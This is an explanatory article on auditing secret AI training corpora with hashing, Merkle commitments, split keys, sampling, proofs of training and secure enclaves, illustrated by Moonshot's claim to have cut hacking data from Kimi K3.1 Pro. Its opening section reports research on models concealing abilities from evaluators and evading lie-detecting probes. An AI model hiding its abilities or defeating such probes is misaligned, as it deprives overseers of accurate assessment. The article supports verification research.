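# Neutral custodians and privacy-preserving audits of confidential AI training data

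## Why a verifier would question a training corpus without reading it

A training corpus is the text, code, images or other data on which a developer trains an AI model. Developers of commercial models often keep theirs secret. A privacy-preserving audit lets an outsider check whether a secret corpus obeys some rule, such as containing no instructions for making a pathogen, while learning as little else as possible. Researchers have proposed several ways to run one. A trusted third party could hold the data, special processors could hide it from the people who operate them, two rivals could jointly inspect a data centre, or the audit could rely on cryptography alone. Most of these arrangements exist only as proposals or small trials. Interest in them comes partly from diplomacy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists data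 and training practices among what states might one day verify about each other's AI, alongside the number and location of their chips.

Testing a finished model can show that it has certain knowledge, but not that it lacks it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of this for evaluators who see only a model's replies. They can establish a lower bound on its abilities but not an upper bound, because a model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can answer as though it drew fewer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) points out that a model hiding an answer can also give the same wrong output as a model that never learned it. The paper instead probes the model's internal activations. The probe picked out the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 across eight models, where guessing would give 0.25, but a model trained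 to evade the probe can defeat it. Developers can also make a model "unlearn" a subject, but light further training then brings some of the knowledge back. Anyone who needs to know that a model never learned something therefore has to check what it was trained on.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, made a claim of this kind on 23 October 2026, when it released a model named Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it had removed cyberattack material from the training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the lab's results on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot thought the skill came from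 security-related content scattered through general training data and from security exercises in the reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model improves by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept its general coding tasks.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, are public, so other laboratories can run their own exploit tests. Those tests would show how well the model hacks, but not what Moonshot deleted. A score of 81% fits a thorough clean-up, if most of the skill comes from ordinary coding data, and fits a careless one just as well. It is also unclear which data the claim covers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports cuts to "the training corpus", but the launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3,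 meaning Moonshot trained an existing model further. An auditor would have to ask whether the cuts included data used to train K3 itself.

The auditor also cannot infer the training data from the model with any confidence. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and that even deliberate attempts at extraction recover only part of the training data. An auditor could also make the opposite error, because models have generated specific passages word for word that were absent from their training data.

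### What each side keeps back

The *prover* is the developer or state that must show its corpus complies with a rule. In the Moonshot case, that would be Moonshot. The *verifier* is the party that wants to check compliance but is not allowed to see the corpus. It could be a regulator, a competitor or a foreign government. Many proposals add a *custodian*, a third party that holds the corpus, the keys to it, or the machines that run the check.

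Provers have good reasons to refuse to open a corpus. The choice and preparation of data are trade secrets, and Shen and colleagues warn that even answering yes-or-no questions about individual documents may reveal a proprietary training pipeline. A corpus may also hold copyrighted books or personal information about people who never consented to its use, so an honest summary could provoke copyright and privacy suits. California's law AB 2013 requires developers to post high-level summaries of their datasets, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but a developer may rationally risk the penalties rather than the suits. The European Union's AI Act also requires a summary, but no policy that Shen and colleagues examined gives outsiders the right to ask whether a particular document is in the corpus.

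A state has more to protect than a company does, because its corpus might include intelligence reports or weapons research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects resistance to verification for this reason, and notes that even the location or capacity of computers could reveal other strategic information.

Verifiers also have secrets to protect. A *hazard list*, the set of prohibited passages or subjects that the verifier wants to look for, may summarize the most dangerous material its experts know. Giving the list to a rival would spread the knowledge that the prohibition is meant to contain. It would also make the check less effective, since a prover who had the list could delete exactly those passages and keep close paraphrases.

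The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way to provide similar secrecy for both sides. The developer and evaluator agree on a program that both can review, run it on inputs that each keeps private, and learn only the result. In the Board's brief, the inputs are a model and a set of test questions, but they could instead be a corpus and a hazard list. A verifier might want to hide the program too, but then the prover would not know what the result reveals. Recent chips can already support some checks of this sort, though the Board doubts that the confidentiality would withstand every state-level attacker.

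Suppose State A has trained a model on 10 billion documents, and State B holds a list of 50,000 hazardous passages that an agreement between the two states forbids using for training. State B wants to know whether any of those passages are in the training data. Even if State A opened its files, one person reading a document a minute, day and night, would need about 19,000 years to get through them. State B could instead ask for what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a yes-or-no answer about whether a given item is in the dataset. But State B cannot check the answer without access to the data itself, so State A could say no even if the item is there.

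### Hashing and encryption

Almost every proposed audit relies on hashing. A hash function turns any digital object, whether a sentence or a film, into one large number, called its hash. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, a lesson from a non-specialist course on private computation, stresses that the same document gives the same hash no matter who computes it, and that changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown document from its cryptographic hash. At a common length of 256 bits, the hashes of State A's 10 billion documents would fill 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. A computer could look up 50,000 entries among them within minutes.

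Swapping hashes does not solve the problem, because hashing hides only what the other side cannot guess. If State A sends its hashes to State B, State B can hash any document, such as a newspaper article or a stolen report, and find out whether State A has it. If State B sends its 50,000 hashes to State A, State A learns which of its own documents are on the list and can remove them before it replies. Hashing also finds only exact copies, so it misses a document with one altered comma, or a hazardous passage inside a longer document that State A hashed whole.

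Hashing is much better at showing whether data has changed. State A can publish a hash of its corpus as a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the data without revealing it. If State A later swaps documents, the corpus will no longer match the published hash. Merkle trees, which are hashes of hashes, make this practical for billions of files.

Encryption, unlike hashing, scrambles data so that anyone with the right key can restore it. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The holder signs the hash of a document with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm who signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. Web browsers rely on such a signature when they display the padlock icon.

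State A could therefore place an encrypted corpus in escrow with a custodian who cannot read it, to be opened only under agreed conditions. The weak point is the check, because an ordinary program cannot search encrypted data until someone decrypts it, and whoever runs the machine then may see everything. Secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that hide data from the machine's operator, are one attempt to prevent this.

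### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides a general vocabulary for problems like this. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, for who may know what, when they may know it and how they may use it. The aim is older than computers. A secret ballot gives the public a count but hides each citizen's vote. A bomb-sniffing dog can signal that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. State B needs a roughly similar check for 10 billion documents.

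Trask and colleagues describe two problems with ordinary disclosure that arise from the nature of information. Anyone who receives information can copy it, and no technical limit then controls how they use it. Information is also often bundled, so a driver's licence proves its owner's age only by also revealing a name, an address and a photograph. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds an "edit problem", in which the holder of a file can alter it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell.

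The framework breaks the task into five parts, which Trask and colleagues compare to the precautions around a letter.

*Input privacy* means that whoever compares State A's documents with State B's list cannot read either. Besides enclaves, the candidates for achieving this are homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted, and secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input secret. Homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation requires less, but the parties must exchange many more messages.

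*Output privacy* concerns what the recipient can infer from the answer, and corresponds to leaving sensitive matters out of the letter. State B learns little about the corpus from a single yes or no, but it learns something about State A's archives if it receives the number and source of each matching document. It could learn as much from a long series of single answers. Differential privacy mathematically limits such inferences, usually by adding noise to answers.

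*Input verification* means checking that each party has supplied the right data for the audit. State B must know that the 10 billion documents under examination are the ones State A used for training, not a copy cleaned beforehand. A commitment made at the time of training would help, provided it is also tied to the model. State A must also check State B's list of supposed hazards, which could contain the titles of 50,000 of State A's own classified reports and so turn the audit into espionage.

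*Output verification* gives State B evidence that the agreed program ran over the whole corpus and produced the "no" that it received. Traditional auditors get this assurance by looking at the records themselves, as a tax inspector goes through a company's cash flows. Trask and colleagues argue that combining output verification with input privacy could let an auditor confirm that the tests ran correctly without seeing the records or learning anything beyond the results.

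*Flow governance* determines who may change the arrangement. In the analogy, it is a safe whose combination only the recipient knows. Someone has to decide, for example, whether State B may add passages to its list or ask again next month. OpenMined distinguishes consensus schemes, in which every keyholder has a veto, from threshold schemes, which require only an agreed share of the keyholders. A veto protects State A from new questions, but it also lets State A block an audit it expects to fail. A threshold scheme removes that power, but someone must then decide who else should hold keys.

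These parts conflict, since every piece of evidence that makes an answer trustworthy also reveals something about what lies behind it. The framework is a vocabulary and a research agenda, and none of the three worked illustrations in the 2020 paper (open research, energy use and credit scoring) involves a training corpus. Bluemke and colleagues apply the framework to AI and cite one real project, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which set out to let civil-society researchers audit recommender systems at Twitter and Microsoft through privacy-preserving software. The companies had agreed to cooperate with researchers, which is an easier setting than two hostile states.

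### The recursive oversight problem

States could avoid most of this machinery by letting a trusted outsider look, as happens with secret recipes. OpenMined gives the example of Coca-Cola, whose formula the public does not know but someone in government had to certify as safe. An inspector with access to both the 10 billion documents and the 50,000 passages could oversee a direct search and report the result, but would then hold the secrets of both State A and State B and be a better target for bribery or theft than either government alone. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Overseeing information creates another, better-informed party that could misuse it, and a second inspector to watch the first would need the same access. Companies can fall back on contracts and courts, but rival states may have no court that both accept, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board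 acknowledges that a third party everyone trusts can be hard to find.

Designers can respond by combining input privacy with output verification so that the overseer cannot see the data, or by dividing the overseer's power among several parties. Each party then holds a share of the data that is useless alone, and nobody can decrypt the data or compute on it unless all the parties consent. OpenMined calls this division "a genuine solution", which is fair only as long as the parties do not collude.

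Blinding has a similar limit, because an overseer who cannot see the data has to trust the program and the hardware. Rivals would need to audit both jointly to be confident that neither contains a backdoor, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Experts cited in the brief disagree about whether verification hardware fit for use between states can be built. The most optimistic estimate is that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible.

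## How a corpus is committed, deposited and locked

A trusted overseer is of little use if State A can alter its corpus just before the check. State A therefore has to publish a cryptographic commitment to the corpus when it trains the model, and somebody has to make sure that the data still exists when State B wants to test it. The cryptography is standard, but using it between rival states on a training corpus is still only a proposal.

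### From 10 billion documents to one number

A Merkle tree lets State A open its commitment (show the data behind it) one document at a time. With a single hash of the whole corpus, State A would have to hand over every document to open the commitment.

State A first splits the corpus into documents and puts them in a fixed order. For each document it draws a salt, which is a long random number, and hashes the salt and the document together. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value is left. That value is the root. With four documents the tree looks like this:

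```
                    root = H(h12, h34)
                   /                  \
        h12 = H(h1, h2)            h34 = H(h3, h4)
         /          \               /          \
 h1 = H(s1,d1)  h2 = H(s2,d2)  h3 = H(s3,d3)  h4 = H(s4,d4)
```

H is the hash function, d1 to d4 are the documents, and s1 to s4 are their salts. State A publishes the root and keeps the rest. If State B later asks for document 3, State A hands over d3, s3, h4 and h12. State B computes h3 from the document and its salt, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the published root. If State A has changed even a comma in document 3, the values will not match. State B learns nothing about the contents of the other three documents.

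The proof stays short as the corpus grows. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a scheme for valuing training data, gives the number of extra hashes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of documents. The tree above needs two, and State A's 10 billion documents need 34, which take up about one kilobyte.

The salts block the guessing attack on plain hashes. State B receives h4 while checking document 3, but to test whether document 4 is a report it has stolen, it would also have to guess a 256-bit salt. Salting also gives two copies of the same article different hashes, so State B cannot count duplicates. However, State B can no longer match its 50,000 passages against the hashes, even if it holds every hash, so any search has to run on a machine that has the documents. State A must also keep the salts safe, because it cannot open a document whose salt it has lost.

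State A should publish the root where the state cannot change it later. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on tampering with audio training data, suggests an append-only public log. In its design, the trainer also checks the data against the root before loading any, and stops if they don't match.

It is safer to commit to the text in the form the model receives than to the raw files. Developers filter, clean and convert raw files before training, and Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, note that current pipelines do not make this step fully verifiable. If the tree's root were computed over the raw files, State B would have to guess what State A added or dropped before training.

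### Four kinds of deposit

A root is only a number, and it becomes useless if State A deletes the corpus, so State A or a custodian has to keep something that State B can test against the root.

| Deposit | Who could read the corpus | What the verifier depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The custodian, and anyone who bribes or robs it | The custodian's honesty |
| Encrypted copy, with the keys held elsewhere | Nobody but the prover, until enough keyholders cooperate | The keyholders, and the prover having encrypted the real corpus |
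| Hashes only | Nobody but the prover | The prover keeping the data and producing it on request |
| Random sample | The custodian, but only the sampled part | A fair draw, and enough prohibited documents to turn up in it |

Depositing a full copy makes the search easiest. If the average document is 5 kilobytes long, State A's corpus comes to 50 terabytes, which fits on a few large disks. But a full deposit also creates the well-informed overseer that Trask and colleagues warn about. A state with intelligence reports in its corpus would probably refuse to deposit one, or at least insist on a right to wipe the site in an emergency.

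A custodian holding an encrypted copy can guard the disks without reading them, but it cannot tell whether they hold the corpus or random noise. The parties could check this at deposit. State A would encrypt each document under a separate key, State B would pick a few hundred documents at random, and the keyholders would release only those documents' keys so that an agreed examiner could check each one against the root. Separate keys also let the parties open some documents later without exposing the whole corpus.

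Under the hashes-only arrangement, State A keeps the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes this arrangement for monitoring large training runs. The prover saves its training code, its data and periodic snapshots of the model, and the verifier receives only hashes. For a check, the prover first confirms that a computing cluster has no lasting storage and cannot communicate with the outside world, then supplies it with the matching files. The weakness is that State A can refuse to produce a document or claim that it burned in a fire. The hash proves that State A once had some document in that position, but not what it contained. An agreement would therefore have to treat a missing document much like a prohibited one, perhaps with a small allowance for honest losses.

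Keeping the data is risky because a corpus may include medical records or classified intelligence, and privacy law may push a company to delete them. The prover can encrypt the files and store them in a secure building in the data owner's country. Large organisations that supplied data, such as hospitals, can keep their own portions and produce them when asked. Small suppliers could be exempt and vouch for their data instead, because a large violation would require an impractical number of them to collude. Somebody would still have to check that they are small. Deleting records within days if nothing looks wrong may suit logs of how customers use a model, but it works poorly for a training corpus, because suspicion may arise long after training ends. Developers also have their own reasons to keep training data, such as debugging and repeat runs.

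Alternatively, the prover can store only a sample chosen by the verifier. State A sends State B a list of hashes, State B picks some without knowing which documents they represent, and State A keeps those documents. State A could easily cheat a mechanical rule that replaced State B's choice, such as keeping every document whose hash falls in a certain range. If the hashes were salted, State A could redraw a prohibited document's salt until the hash fell outside the range.

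### Dividing the key

Once the data is encrypted, access depends on who holds the key. A custodian who holds both the data and the key can read everything, and if State A holds the only key, it can refuse to decrypt the data. A threshold scheme reduces both risks by dividing the key among several holders.

A deposit can be locked so that any three of five holders can open it. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, published in 1979, which encodes the key as the height of a curve at x = 0. If the key is 7, State A might pick the numbers 3 and 2 at random and use the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². It gives each holder one point on the curve. The heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can work out the curve and find the key. Two holders cannot, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through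 both of their points. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

If opening takes *t* of *n* holders, blocking takes *n* − *t* + 1. In a 3-of-5 scheme, both numbers are three, so two holders can die, defect or lose their shares without harm. In a 5-of-5 scheme, opening takes all five holders and blocking takes only one. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a given *n*, raising *t* makes it harder to open the corpus in secret but easier to block an opening.

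The International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three shares to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could collude (Schneier on Security, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, 2025). One trustee lost his share, so nobody could decrypt the result and the association had to hold the vote again, this time requiring only two of the three shares. The loss was an honest mistake, but under the original rule, a government that feared the outcome of an audit could block it by pretending to have lost its share.

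Threshold control has also long protected the key that secures the top level of the internet's naming system. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to take part in activating the hardware that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to the bodies that run the root. The key would become unusable only if at least five of the seven were unavailable.

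For a training corpus, the distribution of shares matters as much as the threshold. If State A and State B hold two shares each in a 3-of-5 scheme and a neutral body holds the fifth, the neutral body can side with either state and open the deposit over the other's objection. If each state holds one share and neutral bodies hold the other three, the neutral bodies can open the deposit without asking either state. The holders also need a way to decrypt jointly, each contributing a partial result, as the association's trustees were meant to do. If they assemble the whole key on one machine, whoever controls that machine can copy the key.

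### How many documents to open

If the agreement allows State B to have a sample examined, the chance of catching a violation follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the share of documents in the corpus that are prohibited. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

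If 10,000 of State A's 10 billion documents are prohibited, the proportion *p* is one in a million. A random sample of 1 million documents has about a 63% chance of including at least one prohibited document, and a sample of 3 million has about a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence requires 3/*p* draws, whatever the size of the corpus. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an easier case from the checking of data-centre records, where 3,200 random checks detect a misreporting rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence.

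Three million documents are only 0.03% of the corpus, but a person reading one a minute without a break would need almost six years, and State A would have to show all of them to the examiner. Rarer violations require larger samples. If the corpus held 100 prohibited documents, the sample would have to be 300 million, and if it held only one, the examiner would have to go through 95% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore support a claim that prohibited material is scarce, but not, realistically, a claim that there is none, even though a single copy of a recipe for a pathogen may be unacceptable.

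The formula also assumes that the examiner recognises every prohibited document in the sample. An examiner who misses half of them needs a sample twice as large. State A can also lower the odds of detection by packing 10,000 prohibited passages into one document, which counts as a single item in the draw. An agreement would need to cap document length or sample by passage.

State A must not be able to predict the draw, or it could arrange the corpus to suit it. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking whether a deep-learning run took place as reported, takes its random numbers from something that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a blockchain. Two states could also produce a random number together with a coin-flip protocol, in which each commits to a secret random number, both reveal their numbers, and they add the two. Neither can control the sum as long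 as neither can back out after seeing the other's number.

China already requires developers to sample their own training data, although for a much looser purpose. A national standard in force since November 2025, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), requires providers of generative AI services to check each data source by random sampling and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It separately requires them to filter all training data. A 5% limit on State A's corpus would allow 500 million bad documents, 50,000 times the number in the example above.

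### A precedent from nuclear arms control

Arms-control researchers have worked out a similar deposit in more detail. In denuclearisation talks, the United States has wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites early on, while North Korea has reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets if the talks collapsed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that North Korea commit to the complete list at the outset with a single hash, which its diplomats could bring on a piece of paper, and then reveal the list site by site.

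The proposal lays a grid over the map of North Korea, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, or roughly every mile. Each of the 151,200 points has its own leaf in a Merkle tree, although only 100 to 200 real sites are expected. The leaf for an empty point holds a commitment to the absence of a site. North Korea can therefore prove that a given place is or is not on the list without revealing anything about any other place.

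The leaf for a real site has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates, its status and a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site, and North Korea could withhold it until shortly before an inspection. The outer layer also contains a random number from each side. North Korea's number works as a salt, and the inspectors' number proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. A corpus could use the same design. State A might first reveal only the source and date of a document, and the text only if those looked suspicious.

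If the United States suspected a hidden site, it would submit the coordinates and North Korea would open the corresponding leaf. A site on the list could wait for its scheduled inspection, but a missing one would call for a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

They also consider that each side may distrust the other's hash function. Each can propose its own, and a suitable combination stays secure if either of the two is. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) builds on the escrow idea, which it traces to a 2005 National Academies report, and pairs the American SHA family of hash functions with the Russian GOST family. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could declare its missile silos under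 cryptographic protection and use public random numbers to select which empty ones to show to satellites. These are also all proposals.

A corpus has no equivalent of the map, because the number of possible documents is practically unlimited and State A cannot set aside a leaf for every text that might have been in its corpus. Philippe and colleagues point to other data structures that can prove absence without an entry for each empty place, but these would prove only that an exact text is absent, and the corpus could still contain a paraphrase of it. Checking that the declaration is complete is harder still. Inspectors can visit suspicious coordinates, and satellite images may reveal a building that is not on the list, but an undeclared text file could be on any disk in the country.

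### Data that nobody declared

The main gap in every deposit described so far is that a commitment fixes what State A declared but does not show that State A used nothing else. State A could commit to 10 billion clean documents, train on them, and also train on a million prohibited ones that it never declared. Every document it opened would match the root, and a random sample of any size would contain no prohibited documents, because the declared corpus would contain none. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes how a developer could do the same by training first on its own private collection and then on the trust's data.

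State B needs evidence that links the declared corpus to the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls a protocol that provides this evidence a "proof of training data". In their protocol, the prover gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, consisting of the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier then tests whether training on that data could have produced those checkpoints.

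A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting weights and the shuffled order in which it goes through the data. Choi and colleagues require the prover to compute the seed by hashing together the hashes of all the documents and one short random number. Changing a single character in one document changes the seed and thus the order. State A therefore cannot train on one corpus and later make up a cleaner one to fit, because the checkpoints would show traces of an order that doesn't match the cleaner corpus's seed.

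Those traces arise because a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this by taking the model's average error on text held out of training and subtracting its error on a given document. In an honest run, the difference tends to peak at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on that document. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. The verifier can look for it using 1% of the data, and this test and the check on the seed together take about 1.3% of the computing power of the original run. For suspicious stretches, the verifier can also repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results, which needs more computing power.

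Their main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and the tests caught all the known attacks they tried. Undeclared data was harder to detect. When they added extra text to one stretch of the run, the memory test did not detect it, because a verifier cannot test for documents it does not know about. The weights did move unusually far during that stretch, and repeating the training exposed the discrepancy. But these additions were large, at 5% or 50% of the data in the stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection, and adding 10,000 documents to 10 billion would be very modest.

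The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance, so it could not have confirmed Moonshot's claim to have removed security exercises from that stage. It assumes the verifier is allowed to see the data and the weights, although Choi and colleagues suggest the prover could disclose only hashes and run the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that attackers had broken earlier schemes of this kind, and that Choi and colleagues tested theirs against single attacks but not combinations.

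Newer designs rely less on statistical traces and more on repeating randomly chosen parts of the training run. In *OVIG* (2026), the provider publishes Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset before training, and a committee later picks random intervals to replay. *SciCheck* similarly commits to the checkpoints after each pass through the data.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have brought the idea closest to practical use. Their software takes a quick fingerprint of the model at every update, hashes the batch of data used in that update, and replays a random 1% of the updates. They tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the setup closest to large-scale training, the run took at most 1.19 times as long with the software as without it. The software reliably caught added, removed and substituted data, whereas the test by Choi and colleagues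 usually missed additions. Zero-knowledge proofs of training could give stronger guarantees, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow for runs of this size.

State B would still have two reservations. The first is that Liu and Sharma spread their simulated cheating evenly over the run, which gives random replays many chances to hit it. If State A squeezed its undeclared documents into 20 updates, replaying 1% of updates would catch it only about 18% of the time, by the same formula as before. State B could demand more replays, but this would slow the run. The second is that the software that signs the record runs on the trainer's own machine, in deliberately scrambled form. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge its output, extract its code or modify it. That may be reasonable for their current application, a public leaderboard for research models, but it is harder to accept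 when the trainer is a state with its own intelligence agencies.

A sound certificate covers only the run State A chose to certify, and State A could train another model in secret. Some researchers therefore want to account for chip use as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a register of everything a data centre's chips have done. Inspectors would re-run part of the declared work and check that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. Cankaya and colleagues have designed, but not built, a device that hashes all traffic into and out of a data centre, which would make it hard for an operator to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. Both ideas suit a search for large secret training runs, but training on an extra million documents would add only about 0.01% to the computation State A spent on its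 10 billion, which could easily fall within the margin of error.

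## How secure enclaves run a query on hidden data

Suppose State A has committed to its 10 billion documents, and State B is satisfied that State A trained its model on them. State B still has to search the documents for its 50,000 hazardous passages, and neither state will show the other its data. A secure enclave could compare the two datasets inside a machine whose operator cannot see them. Cloud companies already rent out such machines, and a few organisations have used them to test AI models, but none of the trials described below searched a training corpus.

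On a modern server, an enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer running inside a larger one. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, to offer similar protection. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) traces the protection to secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

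### One query, step by step

The two states first agree on a program. An exact search might need only a few hundred lines of code to compare each document with the passages and print "yes" or "no". Programmers from both states read the code, because an enclave will run a program even if it leaks data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, stresses that the hardware protects the environment in which a program runs, not the program itself. The programmers must also check the rest of the software on the machine. If the operating system allowed remote logins, for instance, an administrator could log in later and change the search. Each state then builds the software from its source code and hashes the result. The hashes will match only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same file.

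One of the states, or a cloud company, starts the enclave with this software. The other parties ask for a remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware about which program it is running. As the machine starts up, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the collected hashes. Each state sends the enclave a fresh random number and checks that the number appears in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The state then compares the hashes in the report with the ones it computed, and sends no data if they differ.

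The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at start-up. The states use it to set up encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. State A sends its 50 terabytes of documents, and State B sends its 50,000 passages. The program rebuilds the Merkle tree from the documents and their salts, and stops if the root differs from the one State A published. Otherwise it runs the search and sends both states the answer. When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the temporary key, so nobody can read what is left in memory.

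State B may want to keep part of its program secret, such as its method for recognising a paraphrase. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side could hide parts of its code, provided the software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the machine. This suits a developer who wants to hide a model's design, but it suits State A less well because the answer has to leave the machine, and a hidden matching rule could make that answer reveal whether the corpus contains a particular intelligence report.

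### What each state has to trust

An enclave replaces trust in one inspector with trust in several companies, components and people.

| Step | What the states rely on | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the program | Their own code reviewers | A flaw or backdoor leaks data or fixes the answer |
| Checking the attestation | The chip maker's keys and certificates | Another program passes for the agreed one |
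| Sending the data | The link between the attestation and the connection | The data goes to a different machine |
| Running the search | The chip, its firmware and whoever can touch the machine | The host reads the data or changes the result |
| Receiving the answer | The host keeping the machine on | No answer arrives |
| Clearing the memory | The chip destroying its key, and the program saving no copy | Someone recovers the data later |

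Code review takes a lot of skilled work. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing and reporting on Private AI Compute, a Google service that processes users' data in protected machines. The review still excluded the part of the platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP. A search program would be much smaller than Google's service, but the operating system and drivers it runs on would not be much smaller.

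Both states also depend on the chip maker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, users have to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, issues authentic certificates and left no exploitable flaw in the firmware of its security processor. Firmware is the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system. Its lowest layers are closed-source, so the states cannot rebuild them and compare hashes. Even Google's reviewers did not have access to the source code of one component when they reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX.

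Trask and colleagues give two reasons why a customer might accept this. Every user of a chip gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot tamper with it to target one customer. And if the design works as intended, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break it. A company renting a server can sensibly assume that they won't, but that assumption is weaker between governments. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. If State B were the United States, State A would have to believe that no American agency had obtained the signing keys by theft or legal order.

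An attacker can divert a user's connection to an enclave, so that the user checks a genuine enclave but encrypts data to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into this flaw in attested TLS, a protocol for connecting to an enclave. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected products in use, including the system Meta built for private AI processing in WhatsApp. It arises because attestation identifies the software on a machine but not the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses how to show that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data centre.

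Finally, the party that starts an enclave can switch it off. The designers of TDX did not try to prevent this, since a host can refuse to run the machine. State A could use this power to stop any query it expected to fail and blame a power cut. An agreement would need a rule for runs that end without an answer, as it would for documents that State A fails to produce.

### Remote execution without an enclave

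When only the prover has something to hide, a simpler method called remote execution may be enough. The data stays on its owner's server, and the auditor sends a program to run there. The nonprofit OpenMined has developed PySyft, open-source software for remote execution, since 2017.

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the procedure. The owner loads the real data onto a server, along with mock data, which are invented records in the same format. The auditor downloads the mock data, writes a program that works on it, and submits the program to the owner. The owner reads the program and decides whether to reveal the answer it would produce. If the owner approves, the server runs the program on the real data and the auditor downloads the result. State A's mock corpus might be a thousand invented documents with realistic file formats, dates and languages.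 State B's programmers could use it to debug their code without seeing a real document.

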